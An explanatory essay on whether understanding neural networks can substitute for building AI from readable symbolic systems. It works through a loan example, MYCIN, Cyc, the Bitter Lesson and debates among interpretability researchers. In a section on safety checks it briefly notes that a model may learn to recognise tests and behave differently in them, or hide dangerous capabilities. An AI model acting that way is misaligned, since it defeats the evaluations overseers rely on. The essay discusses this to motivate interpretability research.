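# Interpretability and capability: can understanding neural networks replace giving them up for symbolic systems?

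## Symbolic structures, learned representations and what it means to understand them

Neural networks are computer systems whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. They underlie today's chatbots, image recognisers and translation services. Their developers choose the examples and the training procedure, but they do not write the computation that the finished network performs, and they mostly cannot read it. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts stand for and how they produce its behaviour.

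An older tradition in artificial intelligence builds systems from symbolic structures, such as logical rules, graphs, equations or programs, which hold knowledge in discrete parts with explicit rules for combining them. People can read these parts directly, at least when there are few of them. Some researchers who worry about the safety of advanced AI would therefore like to replace neural networks with symbolic systems. Their critics reply that networks are capable because they are not confined to forms people can read, and that it would be better to learn how to read networks.

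### One loan decision, computed two ways

Take a lender that knows three things about each applicant: the number of late payments in the past two years, the share of income that goes on debt, and the average age of the applicant's accounts. (The figures here are invented.) A rule list for the decision might run:

1. If the applicant has made three or more late payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts take more than 40% of income and the accounts are on average less than five years old, refuse.
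3. Otherwise, approve.

An applicant with one late payment, debts at 45% of income and six-year-old accounts gets past rule 1, gets past rule 2 because the accounts are old enough, and receives the loan. Anyone can follow the steps, and a lender who thinks five years is too strict can change only that number.

A small neural network can make the same decision. Write L for late payments, D for debt in tenths of income (so 45% is 4.5) and A for the age of the accounts in years. The network first computes two intermediate quantities, replacing any negative result with zero, and then combines them into a score:

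h₁ = max(0, 0.8L + 0.5D − 0.3A − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −0.4L + 0.6D + 0.2A − 1)

score = 1 − 2h₁ + 0.2h₂

A score above zero means approval. For the applicant above, h₁ is 0.25, h₂ is 2.5 and the score is 1, so the network also approves.

The multipliers, such as 0.8 and −0.3, are the network's weights. The values of h₁ and h₂ for a particular applicant are activations, and units that work side by side, as these two do, form a layer. In a real network, the weights are set by training rather than by a person. Training usually starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on past cases, here past loans.

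The pair (0.25, 2.5) is this network's learned representation of the applicant. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in this way. The first unit rises with late payments and debt and falls with a long history, so "financial strain" might be a fair name for it. The second is high for people who carry a lot of debt, have old accounts and pay on time, a combination that no everyday word quite describes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that a network may use a coherent, reusable unit of information for which people have no name. In large networks, a feature often corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a weighted mix of many units. A network may hold more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap (superposition).

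The two systems disagree on some applicants. Rule 1 rejects an applicant with three late payments, debts at only 10% of income and twenty-year-old accounts, while the network gives the same applicant a score of 1.48 and approves. The network's weights let the long history offset the late payments, and the rule list would need an extra rule to do the same. Eleven numbers define this whole network, so a patient person can check it by hand, but large language models have billions of parameters.

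### What counts as understanding

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs with no intermediate layer, and has cited interpretability as a reason. Lipton (2016) uses this case in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which criticizes researchers across the field for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. The paper distinguishes three kinds of transparency that researchers had been calling "interpretable".

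A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Both loan systems are simulatable. Simulatability depends on size, so Lipton denies that rule lists, decision trees or linear models are interpretable in themselves. An unwieldy rule list can be harder to understand than a compact network. In a decision tree, the path to any single decision may be short even when the whole tree is far too large to survey.

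Decomposability is a weaker requirement, under which each input, parameter and calculation must have an intuitive explanation, even if no one can hold them all in mind at once. The rule list meets this requirement, and the small network meets it in part, since h₁ makes sense but h₂ is doubtful. Even a part that looks clear can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk in a linear model may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

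Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, not the trained model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. When Lipton wrote, there was no comparable guarantee for deep learning, which trains networks with many layers.

Advocates of symbolic systems mostly want decomposability, though they sometimes talk as if simulatability came with it. Ruthenis (2025) is clear about this in *Research Agenda*, a proposal for AI safety work that compares reading the hoped-for system to understanding "a vast complex codebase". Programmers read such a codebase module by module because nobody can hold all of it in their head. People who analyse trained networks also want decomposability, but they must find the parts before they can explain them. A few critics of networks care more about algorithmic transparency. They accept that a capable system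 will contain more facts than anyone could read, and ask for a learning algorithm that stores those facts in a known format.

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, focuses instead on the link between internal variables and things in the world. The word "debt" in rule 2 doesn't affect the computation, so replacing it with a random string would leave every decision unchanged. We would still need to check whether the number it labels really measures debt, and the same is true of h₁. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, name the two concerns separately, using "interpretability" for a grasp of the model's structure and "explainability" for the match between that structure and what people already know about the subject. Writers on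 AI safety tend to use "interpretability" for both, which accounts for some of the misunderstandings in this debate.

All these senses come in degrees and depend on the observer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability to reflect both. A system is interpretable to a user if, once its terms are translated into the user's, the two reach the same result from every input. It is partly interpretable if they match on only some inputs. Checking every input is infeasible for all but toy systems, since there are about 10³⁰ possible images of just 100 black-or-white pixels. In practice, any claim to understand a large model therefore rests on assumptions about its structure.

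### The trade-off argument

The case against symbolic replacements turns on what Gambhir and colleagues call expressivity, the range of functions that a model can approximate. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some tasks, the use of language among them, depend on a very large number of regularities, most of which nobody can state in advance.
2. To do such a task well, a system needs a form flexible enough to capture those regularities.
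3. Structures that people can read have a restricted form: a manageable number of parts, each with a meaning that someone can state, joined by simple rules.
4. Within that form, systems good enough for the task either do not exist or lie beyond any practical search.

Conclusion: a system restricted to structures people can read will do such tasks worse than an unrestricted network.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4, which can be read as a claim about existence or a claim about search. The existence claim is that no program *short or orderly enough to read* would do as well as a network. It has to be limited to readable programs because networks run on ordinary computers, so for any network there is a program that does exactly what it does. The search claim is weaker: a readable solution may exist, but no practical method that works only with readable structures will find it. Someone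 could accept the search claim and still hope to train a network first and translate the result into a readable form.

The conclusion also does not favour networks by itself, because a developer might accept a less capable system in order to have a readable one. Lipton warns against accepting that loss too easily, arguing that a transparent model chosen to win doctors' trust could hold back the improvement of health care, but that is a judgement about one kind of use. The advice to keep the network and study it depends on a further premise, that analysis can recover enough understanding from an unrestricted network. If that premise fails and the trade-off argument holds, developers must choose between a weaker system and an opaque one.

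"Worse" also needs a measure. For the lender, it could be the share of loans whose outcome the system predicts correctly. For a language model, a network that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, researchers often use the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first phase of training on a large body of text. The loss is the average, over all positions in a text, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss at a position is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred, so lower is better. This gives researchers a single number for comparing a readable model with an ordinary one, but an average over all kinds of text can hide the collapse of one skill.

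### Replace, constrain or analyse

One response is to replace the network with a symbolic world-model. Ruthenis wants a process that produces a complete encoding of how the world is and how it changes, in a symbolic language and without any goal-seeking system attached. Ruthenis grants that symbolic methods are a bad way to learn, because the space of symbolic structures is hard to search, so any process can be used to find the model as long as the model itself is symbolic. Ruthenis thinks such a model is possible because people already do something similar when they break a body into organs or an economy into firms until each step fits in working memory. On a much smaller scale, *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a system that explores an unfamiliar environment and writes its model of it as program code, so that people can interpret, edit and verify the model.

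Another is to keep the network but make it interpretable by design, by training it under constraints that make it easier to read. Barez and colleagues distinguish constraints of meaning from constraints of structure. To constrain meaning, the lender could force the two intermediate units to predict "reliability" and "ability to repay", using labels that loan officers had given to past applicants, and let the score depend only on those two units. This is called a concept bottleneck. To constrain structure, the lender could push most of the weights to zero during training, so that each unit draws on one or two inputs, and leave analysts to work out what the units mean. The units in a concept bottleneck are named from the start, but they are limited to concepts that somebody thought of beforehand.

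The remaining option is post-hoc analysis, which means training the network in the ordinary way and studying it afterwards. Analysts look for features and for circuits, the subsets of parts and connections that carry out one behaviour. One tool they use is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) disputes the common view that AI is hard to understand because it is made of large trained blocks of numbers, and that developers should therefore build it from other components.

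Researchers show that a part of a network matters by intervening on it. Suppose an applicant has three late payments, debts at 30% of income and four-year-old accounts. The network computes h₁ = 1.7 and h₂ = 0.4, for a score of −2.32, and refuses. If we set h₁ to zero and leave everything else unchanged, the score rises to 1.08, so the refusal depended on h₁, the unit that looked like financial strain. Observing that h₁ tends to be high in refused cases would have shown only a correlation.

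### What a developer could check, and at what price

Barez and colleagues give several reasons why testing a system's behaviour alone is not enough for safety. A model can reach right answers by a shortcut that fails in new conditions. It may have learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out, because testers may not have tried the input that would trigger it.

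With the rule list, a developer can settle some questions conclusively. For example, reading the rules shows that the lender never refuses a person with no late payments and debts below 40% of income. The network does refuse such a person if the debts are at 39% and the accounts are brand new, but this isn't obvious from the weights until someone does the arithmetic. If symbolic systems could stay readable at the scale of a language model, the same kind of check might cover questions about deception or dangerous knowledge. The drawbacks are the delay and whatever capability these systems would lose if the trade-off argument is right. Nobody has yet built Ruthenis's system, and the proposal's optimistic estimate was three to five years of work.

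A developer with a constrained network could inspect smaller circuits, or see that one applicant's "reliability" score is wrong and correct it by hand. The drawbacks arise mainly in training. An existing network needs at least some retraining, and predictions get worse if the list of concepts leaves out something relevant.

Post-hoc analysis does not reduce the network's capability and can be applied to systems already in use. It requires computing and researchers' time, and it leaves doubt about an explanation's faithfulness, which is the degree to which the explanation matches the computation the model performs. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds to people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adds that an explanation can be correct about the subject and still unfaithful if the model reached the same answer another way.

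*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the lender told the refused applicant that debts were the problem, the explanation would sound reasonable but fail this test. The network would still have refused the applicant, with a score of −0.4, if those debts had been 10% of income instead of 30%. It would have approved the applicant with the same debts and no late payments.

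For a large model nobody can do the sum and compare. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that researchers must fall back on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. One related measure, which Barez and colleagues class under completeness, uses the loss. Analysts replace a network's activations with the version that their explanation reconstructs, and ask how much of the performance survives:

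loss recovery = (loss with reconstruction − loss with the part disabled) ÷ (original loss − loss with the part disabled)

If the original loss is 3.0, disabling the part raises it to 8.0, and the reconstruction brings it back to 3.5, then loss recovery is 0.9. That is high enough for many purposes, but it may not be for a safety check. A behaviour that appears once in a million inputs adds almost nothing to the average loss, so the reconstruction could miss it entirely and still reach 0.9.

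## The historical record: hand-written knowledge against learned knowledge

Researchers have been building both kinds of system since the 1950s, and people who make the trade-off argument usually start from the results. In translation, speech, vision and many other fields, programs that learned from data overtook programs that relied on hand-written knowledge. This evidence is observational, since nobody gave the two approaches equal money, data and computing power. We therefore have to ask what else differed between them.

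### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules. One of the best documented is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984), by the system's builders, describes two main parts: a knowledge base, which stored the rules, and an inference engine, which applied them. One rule was, roughly, that if the organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is streptococcus.

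MYCIN mostly worked backwards from a goal. To find out whether the organism was streptococcus, the engine looked up the rules with that conclusion and made each of their conditions a new goal. If other rules could settle a condition, the engine repeated the process with them. If none could, it prompted the doctor with a question. A doctor who typed WHY saw the rule behind the question, and typing WHY again showed the next rule in the chain.

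The 0.7 is a certainty factor, roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 removes half of the 0.8 that was in doubt, so its factor is 0.5. Two such rules together leave a quarter of the doubt, for a combined factor of 0.75. The method is crude, since nine weak rules at 0.4 each would give any diagnosis a factor of 0.99. The builders concede in *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984) that it works only when few rules apply at once.

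MYCIN's hand-written rules were good enough for expert performance, though. In a 1979 study by Yu and colleagues, eight outside specialists rated treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing that a program had produced some of them. They found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists. Feigenbaum wrote in *Tiger in a Cage* (1993) that expert systems often reached world-class competence, but in narrow areas. MYCIN chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms, and its builders recommended the method for problems with a bounded vocabulary and a predefined set of answers.

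Hospitals never used MYCIN. Its builders had planned a trial on the wards but retired the knowledge base in 1978 without running one. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew with the knowledge base.

### Why the rules ran out

The builders came to see acquiring knowledge as the critical bottleneck. Much of what doctors knew was not written down in usable form, so programmers known as knowledge engineers interviewed them, drafted rules, ran the rules on cases and brought the mistakes back to the doctors. Attempts to do without the engineer largely failed, because the more complex the subject was, the less time the experts could spare. The team had no tool for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts, so it put one person in charge of consistency. The team also considered having a program read journal articles, but preparing the articles would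 have taken as much thought as writing the rules.

They also found that rules good enough for treating patients were not good enough for teaching students, contrary to what they had assumed. One rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight because the drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule linked age directly to the drug and left out the reason. Students could read each rule, but together the rules were a scattered collection of such shortcuts, with no model of medicine to connect them.

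The bottleneck came from relying on human experts. *Learning Linear Causal Models* points out that it appears whether the experts' knowledge is written as rules or as conditional probabilities. A neural network would have fared far worse if engineers had needed to interview doctors to set its weights.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984, thought that programs needed a broad base of common sense and that people would have to write it down. Lenat (1995) described Cyc as an expert system for all everyday objects and actions, with about a million assertions of the kind that encyclopedias leave out. Examples are that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) put the total at tens of millions of assertions, which had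 taken 2,000 person-years of work.

Lenat and Marcus give an example of how Cyc reasons, in which a person sees their daughter take her first step and the program must work out whether the person is smiling. Cyc has rules to the effect that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, that the accomplishments of people we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, and prints the chain of steps as its explanation. Each rule is true only by default, so the result is an argument rather than a proof. If six such rules each held 95% of the time, independently, the whole chain would hold only about 74% of the time.

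Reasoning in Cyc was also extremely slow, because its logic had to be rich enough to express sentences about what one country wants another to worry about. To speed it up, Cycorp, the company that grew out of the project, added more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, many with their own ways of storing the same knowledge. Cycorp kept the general theorem prover as a last resort, but turned it off after noticing that it had timed out on over a million queries in a row.

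Lenat had predicted that, with enough hand-written knowledge, Cyc would begin to learn by reading. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) estimates that its 30 million assertions cost about $200 million and concludes that the predicted breakthrough never came. Cyc did find customers, however. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, with a chain of reasoning for each choice. But Cycorp kept the system closed and did not enter it in public benchmarks, so its capability is hard to compare with a neural network's.

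### Two replacements

In a 2005 machine translation evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 on Arabic to English, and the rule-based system of Systran, a long-established translation company, scored 0.11. The measure, BLEU, counts short word sequences that also appear in human translations. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in 2006 that BLEU badly underrates rule-based systems compared with human judges, so the true gap was smaller. Google still replaced Systran's software with its own.

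Statistical systems of that generation relied on an enormous table of phrase pairs, with probabilities estimated from existing translations. A person could read each entry, such as one giving the probability that *pomme de terre* translates as "potato". In 2016 Google began replacing the table with a neural network. Wu and colleagues reported that year that translation errors fell by an average of 60%, according to people who compared the outputs on simple sentences. The earlier change from hand-written to learned knowledge had still left that knowledge in discrete entries. The change to a neural network kept the learning but gave up the entries, so it is much better evidence for the trade-off argument, although the network also used much more computing.

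In image recognition, learned features beat hand-designed ones at the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with five guesses per photograph. The network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up missed it 26.2% of the time. The runner-up trained its classifier on features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edge directions in each patch of an image. Those features were long lists of numbers, and nobody could have read the system as a set of rules, so the result has little bearing on symbolic systems.

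### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), draws a general rule from such episodes. He argues that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, when it is getting exponentially cheaper. Building their own knowledge into their systems helps at first but later holds them back, while two general methods, search and learning, keep improving as computing power grows. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

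Sutton then claims more broadly that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods that can discover such things. If the contents of minds are that complex, no manageable set of readable parts can capture them, which supports premises 1 and 4 of the trade-off argument.

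The cases show only that people could not write down enough of what was needed. A structure too large for people to write down may still be orderly. Chess is also an awkward example for anyone using the essay to argue against symbolic systems, because the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 won by searching an explicit tree of legal moves, with no neural network. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) notes that Stockfish, today's best chess program, still searches such a tree, now with help from a neural network.

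Nielsen objects that Sutton says "ultimately" without giving a date, so the lesson can't be used to predict what will work best over the next ten years. It is also unclear how the lesson applies to language models. Trask recounts in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that Sutton thinks they are on the wrong path because they learn by imitating people. Trask replies that relearning everything from scratch would take an enormous amount of computing. On either view, the most capable networks depend heavily on knowledge that people had already put into words.

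### Whether networks can have structure

Before neural networks became successful, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a deeper objection to them in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from the fact that mental abilities come in families. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that thinking operates on those parts. They argued that a network has only activations and the associations between them, so someone could just as easily build one that can think the first thought but not the second. In their view, a network whose states did have the right parts and rules would merely be a symbolic system running on unusual hardware.

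Paul Smolensky answered, in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), and a series of papers around it, that symbolic descriptions approximate what happens at a finer level, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Smolensky also showed how a network could hold structure without a separate unit for each part. Let John be the pair (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Multiply each number for a person by each number for that person's role, then add the results:

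John loves Mary: (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2)

Mary loves John: (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2)

Halving the sum of the first two numbers and the sum of the last two recovers the lover. The first pattern gives (1, 1), which is John, and the second gives (1, −1), which is Mary. No single number stands for John, but anyone who knows the method can extract the whole structure. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that parts one can merely extract are not really present and so cannot explain how thinking works.

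Experiments have since weakened the claim that networks cannot behave systematically. Lake and Baroni found in 2018 that a network which had learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" almost always failed on "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. It handled such commands almost perfectly, though it still failed when the answer was longer than any in training. Training can therefore produce systematic behaviour, but this does not make the network readable, since a person cannot interpret Smolensky's four numbers without the key.

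### Hybrids, and models that write programs

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known advocate of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Lenat and Marcus argue that language models produce plausible text without reliable reasoning, and that a system like Cyc could check them because every step of its reasoning can be audited. Language models could also check Cyc, since a logical conclusion with no parallel in human writing should arouse suspicion.

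In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be needed, according to a Scientific American article first published in *Nature*. The poll collected forecasts, and it concerned capability more than interpretability. Sutton told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

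Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI* reports a technical objection from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning. Training works by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, so every component has to respond smoothly. The loan rule from the previous section does not, because moving its debt limit from 40% to 40.1% changes almost no decisions, so the calculation can't show which way to adjust the limit.

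Designers get around this by keeping the symbolic part outside the training loop or by softening its rules into degrees of truth. Jiayuan Mao, for example, used a network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they were arranged. Mao told *Nature* that a pure network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. The hybrid needed a tenth as many to match that, and reached 92% with a hundredth. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that combined symbolic methods with deep learning to provide explanations. Hybrids made up 45% of them and became more common after 2020, but few of the studies tested explanations on people.

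How readable a hybrid is depends on whether its network or its symbolic part handles the difficult steps. In Mao's system, a person can follow the reasoning about positions but has to trust the network's identification of the objects. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, searched an explicit tree of moves, but its strength came from the networks that picked which moves to consider.

Some older arguments about the limits of language models are out of date now that the models can write code. In the *Neurosymbolic AI* article, from the GPT-3 era, the computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri doubted that even optimists expected language models to design operating systems "any time soon—or ever". After OpenAI's o1 failed at a puzzle with eight sliding tiles, Walid Saba wrote in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published by Communications of the ACM, that such models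 would never be able to plan. Current models write, run and debug large programs. A model that cannot solve the tile puzzle directly can write a few dozen lines of code that search all 181,440 reachable positions.

Marcus's side can fairly point out that the exact reasoning then happens in a symbolic program, and Sutton's side can reply that a network learned to write that program without anyone building it in. This only partly helps someone who wants to understand the whole system. The search program is easy to check, but the network that wrote it is as opaque as before, and a developer who checks one program learns little about the next.

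Such models can now draft thousands of rules and programs, which reduces the manual work that led to Cyc's failure. *One Life to Learn* describes a system that does this on a small scale by writing its model of an environment as code.

### What the record can support

The systems in this history differ in two respects, who produced the knowledge and what form it took:

| | Parts that people can read | Parts that people cannot read directly |
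|---|---|---|
| **Written or designed by hand** | MYCIN, Cyc, rule-based translation | Edge features for images |
| **Learned from data** | Phrase tables, decision trees | Neural networks |

In most of the famous defeats, a hand-written symbolic system lost to a learned neural network, so these cases don't show whether it lost because it was symbolic or because it was written by hand. The trade-off argument has to rest on comparisons between symbolic and neural systems that were both learned. Google's switch from phrase tables to neural networks for translation is one such comparison, and benchmarks on tabular data provide others.

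Some of Cyc's problems count against symbolic rules in general, including learned ones. Learned rules would also have exceptions, and reasoning with them in an expressive logic would be just as slow. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told *Nature* that turning common sense into mathematics "is almost surely a bad idea", partly because so many of its rules have exceptions.

A method can also fail because it is tried too early. Neural networks disappointed their supporters in the 1980s and 1990s, before large datasets and fast computers arrived, and anyone judging by the record in 1995 would have dismissed them. Automatic search for symbolic knowledge may also have been tried too early. Lenat's 1976 program AM used about 250 hand-written rules of thumb to search for new mathematical concepts and soon ran out of interesting ones, but it ran on a computer with very little memory. Its failure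 is weak evidence about what search could find today, or about whether a network could find the knowledge first and another method could then make it readable.

The historical record provides the least evidence about the existence claim, that no readable program would do as well as a network. A failed search is evidence against a thing's existence only to the extent that the search would have found it. Suppose we start by giving such a program a 50% chance of existing. If it doesn't exist, decades of writing rules by hand were bound to fail. If it exists but has millions of parts, they would still have had, say, a 90% chance of failing. The failure of hand-written AI should then lower our estimate that the program exists from 50% to about 47%.

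## Would an equally capable symbolic system be easier to understand?

Advocates of symbolic systems assume that people would understand a symbolic system better than a neural network that predicted text or recognised images equally well. Several researchers have questioned this, mostly with thought experiments, because nobody has such a symbolic system to examine.

### The sprinkler graph without its labels

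A standard example from Judea Pearl's work on causality is a graph of five variables joined by arrows. The season affects both rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The graph is easy to follow. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth replaces the labels with random strings, so "rain" might become V5 and "sprinkler" Q2. As with the word "debt" in the loan rules, this leaves the computation unchanged. The same graph could describe sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep quality, which in turn affects the next day's productivity.

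Some understanding remains without the labels. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a given season it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler runs on 40%, independently, and the pavement is wet whenever either happens. On a day when the pavement is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.3 ÷ 0.58, or 52%. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance falls back to 30%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Someone who sees only random strings, such as Q2 for the sprinkler and V5 for rain, can still work out that on such a day, learning that Q2 was on makes V5 less likely. They can also see from the arrows that forcing Q2 on would leave V5 unchanged, but they can't tell that the graph is about the weather.

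Wentworth sees interpretability as the search for that missing knowledge. To interpret a network, researchers might look for a unit that responds to trees and check that it does so reliably. To interpret the graph, they would have to ignore the label and work out what the variable tracks in the world. Wentworth considers these the same problem and thinks we are no better at solving it for graphs than for networks. The label can even mislead people, because those who read "tree" on a node tend to think they know what the node represents.

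Some labels are informative, though. If an engineer connects a variable to a rain gauge, the label "rain" records where its values come from, and anyone can check the gauge. The argument therefore applies mainly to graphs whose variables a program has created from data. Wentworth told critics that these graphs are the fair comparison, since nobody could write a graph by hand that solves the problems neural networks solve.

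One of those critics argued that it would be great progress to discover that a network was updating probabilities on a huge causal graph, even if nobody could yet say what the graph's nodes meant. A developer who uses such a graph from the start, the critic reasoned, already has that progress. Wentworth partly accepted the point. A graph comes with a list of its variables, which analysts of an ordinary network would first have to find, though naming the variables may be just as hard with a graph.

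### How many parts need a name

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth's point but thought the title claimed too much. If a symbolic model needs 5 unlabelled parts to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, the symbolic model is obviously easier to understand. But if the symbolic model needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, people will understand neither. Byrnes expects symbolic models with human-level abilities to have billions of unlabelled parts, and suggested a title saying that they "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

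Between these extremes, the ratio could matter a lot. An analyst who identified one part per minute would get through about 120,000 in a working year. At that rate, 10 million parts would take one analyst 83 years, which a large team could manage, while 10 billion would take 83,000 years. Nobody knows where in this range a symbolic equivalent of a language model would fall.

Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that fit data, are more hopeful. They distinguish models with unclear names from models with unclear structure, and say their methods avoid the latter because people design the space of programs to be searched. To show that large models can be readable, some cite the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and GLEAMviz, a simulator of epidemics. Programmers can read and change any part of such systems.

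These examples show that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. But people wrote all three, using theories they already had. A renderer encodes the physics of light, while the shape of a particular chair is stored in a separate file, often as a long list of coordinates. The defenders admit that automatic methods are far from producing such systems from data. Byrnes doubts that the systems would stay readable even if automatic methods could produce them, because a model of the whole world would have to cover tires, etiquette and the tricks mathematicians use in proofs. It seems unlikely that anyone would find an English name for each of its rules of thumb.

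Gédéon and Segerie (2024), in *Constructability*, propose that language models write AI systems in plain code, one reviewed change at a time. They point to the chess program Stockfish, which did not use a neural network until 2020. In the years before that, it gained more than 700 Elo points while its code stayed about the same length. A player rated 700 points above an opponent should score about 98% in a match. Capability can therefore grow a lot without the code growing, at least in a game with fixed rules.

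They also tried the approach on photographs, building a flower detector from small networks that each recognised one thing, such as petals or the disk at the centre of a flower. This modular system scored 76% on a test where guessing would score 50%. A single small network trained in the ordinary way scored 92%, so the modular system made three times as many errors. It was a quick prototype, and more work might have narrowed the gap. The result is still mild evidence for the trade-off argument, since the modular system did so much worse even though its parts were neural networks.

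### Two ways to add on a clock

Johannes Mayer, who hopes to understand intelligence well enough to program it directly, answered Wentworth with an example from arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A one-line program can calculate this by adding the numbers, dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do the same kind of addition on a "clock" with 113 hours and reported in 2023 that it had learned to use trigonometry.

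On a 12-hour clock, the network's method would work as follows. Space the hours 30 degrees apart around a circle, and describe each by the cosine and sine of its angle. Nine is at 270 degrees, which gives (0, −1), and five is at 150 degrees, which gives (−0.87, 0.5). The standard formulas for adding angles then give the position of the sum:

cosine of sum = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of sum = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

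This is the point at 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores every hour by the cosine of the angle between that hour and the sum. Two o'clock scores 1, but one o'clock and three o'clock score almost as high, at 0.87. The network gets a clearer result by repeating the calculation with a different spacing. If the hours are 150 degrees apart, two o'clock again scores 1, while its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. Nanda's network used five spacings.

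Mayer argues that the trigonometric method would be harder to understand than the one-line program even if someone wrote it out in Python with helpful names. The network had found an obscure solution to a problem that has an obvious one, so Wentworth's title is wrong in at least this case. But the example also poses a problem for making networks readable by translating them into code. The translation would be a page of trigonometry, and someone would still have to notice that it computes a remainder.

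*Deep learning as program synthesis* sets out the hypothesis that training a network is already a practical form of program search, with the resulting program stored in the weights. If so, networks and symbolic systems differ partly in which programs their searches find first. For modular addition, a search through short Python programs would soon try the remainder operator. Training favours methods it can build up by small adjustments to multiplications and additions, so it would more readily find a method based on trigonometry.

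Byrnes replied that arithmetic is a poor guide because the one-line program has no unlabelled parts, whereas any program for a real-world task would have some. Byrnes instead compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to one written in five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names, and said the Python would be easier to understand, but not by much. Mayer countered that code can be rewritten step by step into a clearer form that does exactly the same thing. This is a real advantage, but rewriting can remove only the complexity that the task doesn't need.

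### Is it the matrices or the world?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn thinks that nearly all of the difficulty of understanding neural networks comes from the complexity their task requires. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple connected units, that matrices are the easiest such form to inspect, and that they are hard to understand because the world they model is complex.

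The evidence that intelligence needs many simple units comes from evolution and from the engineering record in the last section. Animals became smarter by adding neurons, even when this had serious drawbacks, such as the large heads that make human childbirth dangerous. 1a3orn does not call this evidence proof. Evolution works by small changes, so there may be better designs it could not reach, just as it never produced animals with wheels. The engineering record is also limited because it mostly compares learned systems with hand-written ones.

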